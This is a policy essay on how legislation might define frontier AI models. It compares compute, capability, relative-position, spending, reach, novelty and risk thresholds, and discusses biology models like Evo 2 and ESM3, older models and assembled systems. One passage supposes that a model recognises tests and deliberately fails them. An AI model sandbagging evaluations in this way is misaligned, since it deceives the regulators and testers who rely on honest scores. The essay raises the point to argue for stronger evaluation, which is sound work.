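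Suppose the test consists of 100 simulated break-ins, and a model qualifies if it completes at least 50. With one attempt at each, a model completes 35. A real attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked and try again. If the model had a 35% chance on every task and its attempts were independent, three attempts would succeed on

1 − (1 − 0.35)<sup>3</sup> = 73%

of the tasks. In practice a model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly, so the gain would be smaller, but it could easily be enough to cross the threshold. More tokens or a better scaffold could also raise the score. If the testers leave the model's safety training in place, they may record a refusal as an inability, although someone who stole the model could train it not to refuse.

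A model may also recognise that it is taking a test, perhaps because the simulated network is unrealistically small. Suppose it can complete 60% of the tasks, but recognises 40% of them as tests and deliberately fails those. If the tasks it recognises are no harder or easier than the rest, it will score 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Recognition can also make the score too high. A model might take part in an obvious exercise but refuse to attack a real hospital, or it might remember the answers from its training data.

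A model's success in a well-designed test is therefore better evidence than a failure. Regulators can add a model to the frontier category after one good demonstration of a dangerous ability, but they should require much more thorough testing before exempting a model.

Another weakness is that the final score comes only after training. Developers can test early versions, but reinforcement learning or a new tool may change the result. The benchmark also needs frequent updates. If the NSA's test does not include breaking cryptography, for example, a model could make the kind of discovery that companies reported in December and still get a low score.

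A definition is easier to update if its details are in a regulation. *Legal Considerations* distinguishes specific capability criteria from general descriptions that leave the evaluation to later interpreters. It suggests that specific criteria suit regulations, which agencies can change, and that statutes would more typically use general descriptions.

### Relative position: the twelve-month rules

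The Frontier Model Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that companies have widely deployed for at least twelve months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best.

Both rules compare a model with the best performance of a year ago. Let *F*(*t*) be the highest score any model has reached by time *t*, in years, and let *c* be the score of the model in question. If companies deploy each record-breaking model widely as soon as it is ready, the Forum's rule is roughly

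*c* > *F*(*t* − 1)

and the other rule is *c* ≥ *F*(*t* − 1), counting a model's lag from the date when something better first appeared.

Suppose the best model scores 170 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in January 2027. The frontier has recently risen by about 14 points a year. The table shows what happens by January 2028 if it continues at that pace, stalls, or speeds up threefold:

| Progress during 2027 | Best score, January 2028 | Cut-off (best score a year earlier) | Gap between best and cut-off |
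|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 184 | 170 | 14 points |
| None | 170 | 170 | 0 points |
| 42 points | 212 | 170 | 42 points |

The cut-off is the same in all three cases, so developers would know it a year in advance, but they would still have to predict their own model's score.

If progress stalls, the category shrinks until it contains only the best model and any that tie with it. A rival at 165 was in the category in January 2027 but is out a year later, although it is no further behind. Under the Forum's rule, even a new model that ties at 170 is out. The record-holder can't outperform itself, so it stays in only if the Forum compares it with *other* models.

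If progress speeds up, a model at 171 still counts as frontier, although it is 41 points behind the best, about the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. A wide category makes some sense in this case, because testers would have had only a year to study many new abilities. But it could also leave them with too many models to test.

The Forum's twelve-month clock is harder to apply when a company restricts access. Anthropic released Mythos to about 50 organisations in April 2026 and expanded access to about 200 in June, Mondaq reports. That is hardly wide deployment, so the clock might not have started. Brundage and colleagues' rule is also hard to apply if the best model exists only inside a company, because outsiders don't know how far behind it everyone else is.

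Measurement is also imprecise near the cut-off. Epoch AI's plausible range for Claude Fable 5 covers 6.5 points, which is almost half a year of progress at the recent pace. A company could also game the definition by training a model to do badly on the chosen benchmarks, but this is less of a worry because companies want high scores to attract customers.

### Company: regulating the developer

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies. They argue that risk comes from a developer's digital systems, hardware and governance together, and that a model can cause harm even if nobody outside the company uses it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) similarly argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses.

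A law could instead cover any company whose AI research spending or revenue exceeds a set amount. The company would know it was covered months before it released anything. Officials would not have to decide whether each fine-tuned version is a new model, or whether synthetic data counts towards training compute. The law could also cover the company's experiments and the agents it uses internally.

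Some important activities make more sense at the level of the company. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that the reworked FRONTIER Act would require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI systems to develop their own successors largely without people (recursive self-improvement). A company could do this for months without releasing a model.

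Research spending is a better trigger than revenue, which a well-funded start-up may lack for years. Accountants can audit spending, but lawmakers would have to decide what counts as AI research, since a company may use the same data centre to train a new model at night and serve customers during the day. A company could also divide the work among subsidiaries, so the law would have to count spending across the whole corporate group.

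New entrants are the main difficulty. Suppose a law covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year, and a leading company spends exactly that to reach a dangerous ability in 2027. If the cost falls to a third each year, a newcomer could reach the same ability for about $333 million in 2028 or $111 million in 2029, and would be exempt in either year. The leading company's tests should have given governments some warning by then, but a warning doesn't make the newcomer secure its model.

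A company-based law can require a large developer to test an open-weight model before releasing it, but any number of small companies can then modify the model without spending enough for the law to cover them. If the original developer is small or abroad, the law may never require the test.

These objections seem strong against a law that uses company size alone, but much weaker against using size to decide which companies must have good security, trained staff and outside audits. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), by an expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, is sceptical of generic company characteristics, such as headcount. Spending on AI is more relevant because it at least measures work on the technology.

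### Reach: counting users

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, considered reach in its 2025 studies on how to classify general-purpose models. The AI Act already uses reach as one criterion, and presumes that a model has a high impact once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

How widely a model is used matters most for ordinary mistakes. If a model gives dangerous medical advice once in every million conversations, it will do so about 100 times in 100 million conversations and probably never in 10,000. A widely used model can also cause more disruption if it fails.

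The number of users is a poor guide to the risk of deliberate misuse, because one capable attacker may be enough. Mythos had about 200 user organisations in June, which would have been far below the European threshold, but its cyber abilities had already worried the American government enough that it issued an executive order.

Even counting users is hard. Suppose the bank's assistant runs on a frontier model and serves 2 million people. The developer might count only the bank, as one business customer, or all 2 million people, if it knows about them. A software company that resells access could serve thousands of businesses through one account without the developer knowing about them. The developer of an open-weight model can count downloads from its own page, but not other copies or the people who use the model.

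Most importantly, nobody knows a model's reach before release. A developer can forecast it from the number of people who used its previous model, but a start-up has no such record. Reach is more useful for adding duties after release, such as reporting outages or giving customers notice before withdrawing a version. The threshold would need regular review, because a level of reach that is exceptional today may be fairly ordinary in three years.

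### Novelty: treating a model like a new chemical

In the United States, a company that wants to manufacture a chemical missing from the official inventory must usually notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days in advance. Officials review the chemical because nobody has much experience with it, and they don't have to know that it is dangerous to do so.

Lawmakers could treat poorly understood models in the same way. A developer would notify a regulator if its model had a new design, used a new training method, or did much better than any familiar model at an important task. As the regulator gained experience with a type of model, it could add that type to a list of familiar ones, and later models like it would face fewer checks. This fits the original case for frontier regulation, which was partly that dangerous abilities can appear without warning.

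The comparison fails when someone has to decide whether a model is new. A chemist can check a substance's molecular structure against the inventory, but every newly trained model has different parameters. By that standard every model would be new, including a bank's latest model for predicting loan defaults. Comparing abilities and training methods would be more useful, but experts could disagree about how large a difference makes a model new. Developers would also have an incentive to describe a major advance as a routine upgrade.

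Chemical regulation also shows why regulators shouldn't assume that familiar things are safe. The American inventory began in the 1970s with roughly 62,000 chemicals already in use, most of which the agency had never reviewed. An AI regulator that exempted every existing type of model could repeat the mistake. Regulators have good reason to look closely at new models, but old ones still need attention if somebody finds a new danger in them.

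### Risk: the best target

All of these measures are substitutes for what lawmakers care about, which is how much harm a model is likely to cause. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes addressing this directly by having government agencies set hazard levels for AI, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each would require its own safeguards.

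A simple measure of risk over a year is

*R* = *p*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + …

where each *p* is the probability of a particular kind of incident and *h* is the harm it would do. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 billion disaster in a year, that incident contributes $1 million to its expected harm. If the chance is 1 in 100, it contributes $100 million.

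Nobody can reliably distinguish those two probabilities for a new model. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, a common statistical rule puts its probability at no more than about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that the chance of a disaster is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 model-years without one. No frontier model has a record close to that long, and conditions would change long before one did.

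Nuclear inspectors can measure how much radioactive material a building holds, but an AI model's risk depends on its abilities, who has access to it, which tools it can use and how well other people defend themselves. The same model could be low-risk on a closely monitored server and high-risk after a thief copies it.

Hazard levels are still worth developing if they refer to things that testers can observe. One level might cover any model that can complete a certain kind of attack without help, and require stronger security for those models. That would combine a capability test with a policy, which is probably as close as a legal definition can get to risk. The definition would have to name the ability precisely, because a developer asked only whether its model is "high-risk" has an obvious reason to answer no.

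### Combining the tests

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts possible thresholds into four groups, based on the developer, the resources used to make the model, the model's properties, and its effects after release. Its scoping chapter recommends choosing a threshold to suit a rule's purpose. It calls training compute the most attractive measure of resources for now, but recommends combining it with other measures for most purposes.

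The table uses the four criteria from the start of this section. The judgements are approximate and assume that a law uses each option alone.

| Option | Known before release? | Reliable to measure? | Hard to game? | Keeps up with progress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, usually before training | Fairly, for the developer | Fairly, except through distillation and similar methods | No, unless somebody updates it |
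| Capability | Only after testing | Fairly for success, poorly for failure | Only with private questions and strong elicitation | Yes, if testers update the tasks |
| Relative position | Cut-off yes, score no | Fairly, except near the cut-off | Fairly | Yes, but its width changes with the pace |
| Company spending | Yes | Yes, once the law defines AI research | Fairly, if the law counts affiliates | Partly, because newcomers' costs fall |
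| Reach | No | Poorly for resold and open-weight models | No | Partly, because ordinary products gain users |
| Novelty | Partly | Poorly | No | Yes, if the list of familiar models is current |
| Risk | Only as a rough forecast | Poorly | No | Yes in principle |

How a law combines the tests matters as much as which tests it uses. Suppose a compute test and a capability test each miss 20% of dangerous models, and their mistakes are unrelated. A law that covers models meeting *either* test would miss 4% of the dangerous ones, while a law that requires *both* would miss 36%.

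A law that covers models meeting either test also covers more harmless models than one that requires both. If each test wrongly includes 10% of harmless models and their mistakes are independent, "either" includes 19% and "both" includes 1%. Real mistakes are unlikely to be completely independent, but the trade-off remains. "Either" is the better choice where the first duty is only to notify a regulator and allow testing, because that burden on a developer is small compared with the harm of missing a dangerous model. A heavier duty, such as delaying a release, should depend on the results of that testing.

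LawAI, a legal research organisation that commented on a draft of the California report, supports much the same sequence. It calls compute thresholds an excellent initial filter and capability evaluations a particularly promising complement. It also recommends exemptions and several tiers of duties, so that the rules don't depend entirely on one number.

A workable law could therefore use published thresholds for compute and company spending to identify which developers it covers before training begins. Those developers would have to test their models for specific dangerous abilities, and independent experts would check the most serious results. Developers would have further duties after release if their models were widely used. Once a model was more than a year behind the best model, its developer could apply for an exemption, but the regulator would refuse if the model still had a dangerous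 ability.

Someone would also have to keep the definition current. LawAI recommends that legislators state the law's purpose, require periodic reviews, and assign updates to a body with the necessary information and expertise.

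## Which systems do the definitions misplace?

California's law, the EU's AI Act and the Frontier Model Forum's rule all exclude a spam filter and almost certainly include GPT-6 Astra. Their classifications are stranger for specialised biology models, models that used to be the best, and systems that combine several smaller models.

### How biology models learn

Evo 2 learned from DNA much as GPT-3 learned from text. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained it to predict the next letter of DNA, using 9.3 trillion letters from bacteria, plants, animals and other forms of life (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*).

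A researcher judges a mutation by comparing the probability Evo 2 gives to the DNA before and after the change. A large drop suggests that the mutation is harmful, because evolution tends to remove such mutations. This method identified harmful mutations in human genes without any labelled examples.

Evo 2 can also write DNA. Given the first 10,500 letters of a very small bacterium's genome, it produced sequences of about 600,000 letters. Nearly 70% of the genes in these sequences contained recognisable parts of known proteins, compared with 18% for its predecessor. This result doesn't show that such a genome would keep a cell alive.

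ESM3 works on proteins. According to Biohub's *ESM3*, its developers hid parts of each protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure and function, and trained the model to fill them in. A researcher can specify a few features and have the model complete the rest. In one experiment, the developers gave ESM3 part of the core of a natural fluorescent protein and tested 96 of its designs in the laboratory. Several glowed, including a faint one unlike any known protein, which the developers used as the starting point for another 96 designs. The brightest of those was about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins, although it differed from its closest known relative at 96 of its 229 building blocks.

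### The lower threshold for biological data

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had a separate interim threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. As *Legal Considerations* records, it was 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousandth of the order's general threshold. Brixi and colleagues give training estimates for three large biology models:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10<sup>23</sup> | Share of 10<sup>26</sup> |
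|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 2.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 22.5 | 2.3% |
| ESM3 | 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10.7 | 1.1% |
| xTrimo | 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 6 | 0.6% |

The biological threshold was low enough to cover all three, but it applied only to models trained on sequence data. A program that designs drug-like molecules, such as the toxic-molecule system that Anderljung and colleagues described, is trained mostly on chemical data, so it would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to qualify.

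The order is no longer in force. California, New York and Illinois kept its general compute threshold but not its biological one. A lawyer could argue that Evo 2 passes the states' test of generality because it is general within biology, but the states' compute threshold is still more than 40 times what Evo 2 used in training.

The EU's guidelines probably exclude Evo 2 too. Its training compute is above their guide figure, but it produces DNA rather than text, speech, images or video.

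Tests of general capability miss these models too. Like Stockfish, Evo 2 can't process most of the questions used for the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it would score almost nothing however good it was at biology. The government benchmark under Executive Order 14409 measures only cyber abilities.

Anderljung and colleagues leave out dangerous narrow models on the grounds that their builders intend or foresee the harm. That reason doesn't apply to Evo 2 or ESM3, whose developers built them for research and medicine.

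### Risks and safeguards in biology

General and specialist models create different dangers. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarises experts' concerns about both. Some worry that language models give more people access to biological knowledge, and others that specialist tools may increase what skilled people can do. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that policies designed for chatbots, such as reporting rules for models with very high training compute, may do little about specialist tools.

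RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an assessment that rated 13 of 57 leading tools "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning they should be followed up case by case. Some of the Red tools predict mutations that might help a virus escape the immune system.

Few developers of biology models report any safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* examined 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found documented safeguards for 95% of the frontier language models but only 1.4% of the others. Many of the others may not need safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) distinguishes tools that contribute to biological design from those used for harmless classification or quality control.

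Evo 2 is one of the exceptions. Its developers trained it without DNA from viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, which made the model poor at predicting or writing such sequences. When they tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the results were effectively random. Anyone can download the model, and the developers caution that further training could weaken this protection.

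There is a good case that present concern about these models is overstated. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* raises concerns about weak safeguards, but still judges that Evo 2's actual misuse risk is most likely low because other public biology models already outperform it. A design also has to work in a laboratory, and most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial could not complete the core laboratory tasks even with a language model's help. Larger models may not add much danger either. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* describes the gains from scale in biology as modest or inconsistent, and reports that experts suspect the cause is a shortage of data rather than compute.

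These points are persuasive about Evo 2 and amateurs, but less reassuring about skilled laboratories. GovAI's reason for not worrying much about Evo 2 also does not reassure us about the models that outperform it.

If data matters more than compute, even a threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> is based on the wrong measure. According to Epoch AI, the leading protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as more specialised biology models. A compute threshold therefore tends to include the broad models and miss the specialised ones, regardless of which are more dangerous. Black, Webster and colleagues (2026) argue that the type of training data is closely tied to the abilities that worry biosecurity experts. A rule could therefore cover any model trained on certain data about pathogens, whatever the model's size. Evo 2's poor results on viruses support this approach, but researchers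 don't yet know how much a model can learn about one organism from data on its distant relatives.

Such a rule would fit better in a biosecurity law than in a frontier AI law. Universities produce most of the publicly documented biology models, and a duty to publish a corporate safety plan would make little sense for a research group of six people. Leaving specialist models out of the frontier category is reasonable if another law deals with them. Some defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, don't depend on the model. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes that a later executive order renewed the revoked order's funding condition for this screening.

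### Models that used to be the best

A relative definition drops a model once it has fallen far enough behind, while a fixed compute threshold covers it for ever. Data from Epoch AI show how odd the results of a fixed threshold can be:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities index | Above 10<sup>25</sup> (EU)? | Above 10<sup>26</sup> (US states)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 126 | Yes | No |
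| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> (speculative) | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 148 | No | No |

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is about as capable as Grok 4 and far more capable than GPT-4, but it is the only one of the three below both thresholds. Under the twelve-month rules, all three were frontier models at release but no longer are.

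In California, keeping Grok 4 in the category puts little burden on its developer, since many of the duties apply when a company releases a new model. But the law covers anyone who "has used" the threshold amount of compute. Read literally, this means a company that trained one such model would remain a frontier developer even if it only made small models afterwards.

The case for exempting old models from frontier rules depends on how soon others can get the same abilities. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones since January 2026. The open models were four months behind on average, or 8 points on the index. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had found a lag of three months and 7 points, so the gap had not closed.

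Open models may lag by more than four months. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and found that the public ones may understate the lag by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. However, some of the difference could be due to outside companies running the open models badly.

The lag also measures how long an open model takes to match a particular closed model, not how far it is behind the best one. Using a different index, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

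Even if open models lag closed ones by eight months, people can download a roughly equivalent model well before the closed one is a year old. By the time a twelve-month rule removes the closed model from the category, strict security for its parameters protects little that a thief couldn't get legally, unless the model has a dangerous ability that the open ones lack. The open model would still have been in the category at its own release, which is the best time to require tests because its developer can't withdraw it later.

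Whether a model becomes less risky once a better one exists depends on the type of danger. Cybersecurity risk should often fall, because defenders can use the newer model to find and repair the flaws the older one would exploit, although a hospital that hasn't patched its computers gets no benefit from this. Biological risk doesn't fall in the same way, because a better model doesn't make people immune to a pathogen.

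Wider access can also outweigh better defences. Suppose one person in a million would try to misuse an ability. If a developer limits the model to 2,000 approved users, probably none of them would try. If 5 million people later use an open model with the same ability, about five would.

A model falling behind the frontier is therefore a good reason to end a duty to study its new abilities, but not to end safeguards against any dangerous ability it has.

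### Systems assembled from smaller parts

In one documented case, Evo 2 and two specialist models also did together what none of them could do alone. Cells pack some stretches of DNA tightly and leave others open, which affects which genes they can use. Brixi and colleagues wanted to write DNA with open stretches in chosen places. Evo 2 alone gave them no way to target a particular pattern. The specialist models, Enformer and Borzoi, could predict the pattern from a sequence but were not built to write DNA.

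The researchers combined them in a loop. Evo 2 generated many continuations, each 128 letters long. Enformer and Borzoi predicted how open each would make the DNA, and the software kept the continuations closest to the target. Evo 2 then continued from those.

The main measure, AUROC, was how well the predicted pattern separated the places meant to be open from those meant to be closed, with 0.5 being no better than chance and 1 being perfect. The designs scored about 0.9 when the researchers generated at least 30 proposals per step and kept the best two. They also wrote "EVO2" in Morse code, using short open stretches for dots and long ones for dashes. Replacing Evo 2 with random proposals gave worse results for the same number of letters sampled, and the DNA looked unnatural.

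The same predictors guided and scored the designs, so a high score alone could have meant that the search had exploited the predictors' errors. The version published in *Nature*, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), reports that laboratory experiments confirmed such patterns.

This system is not dangerous, but it shows a gap in the definitions. Using more proposals improved the designs without adding training compute. The American state laws also count each model's compute separately. If a company connected 20 different models, each trained with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the total would be 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, but no single model would cross even the European threshold. South Korea's law refers to an AI *system*, so a regulator might try to add up the compute of all the models.

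Adding them up would be a poor solution, because twenty models with the same skills may be hardly more useful than one, while a travel website that used three companies' frontier models could exceed any threshold. It is better to test what the assembled system can do. Brundage and colleagues warn more generally against drawing conclusions about a whole system from tests of one component.

A general model operating specialist tools is the more worrying combination, because it could let untrained people use tools that normally require an expert. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading language models as agents. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic research problem. They could run two tools, including ESM3, but most did so unreliably.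 Many failures came from mishandled data, and giving the agents more biological information didn't consistently help. The leading closed models often refused tasks involving viruses, or the companies' filters blocked the tasks.

The tasks were simple, so the study shows that agents can begin to use such tools, but not that they can complete a dangerous project. The results also suggest that developers can cover the combination by testing a frontier model with the best specialist tools connected and training it to refuse dangerous uses of them. Frontier laws can require both without classifying ESM3 as a frontier model.

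Some combinations contain no frontier model. Kimi K2.5 and ESM3 together took about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, which is below the European threshold. If a small laboratory connected two models like these, it might be the only party that knew what the combination could do, and current frontier laws would probably not require it to test anything.
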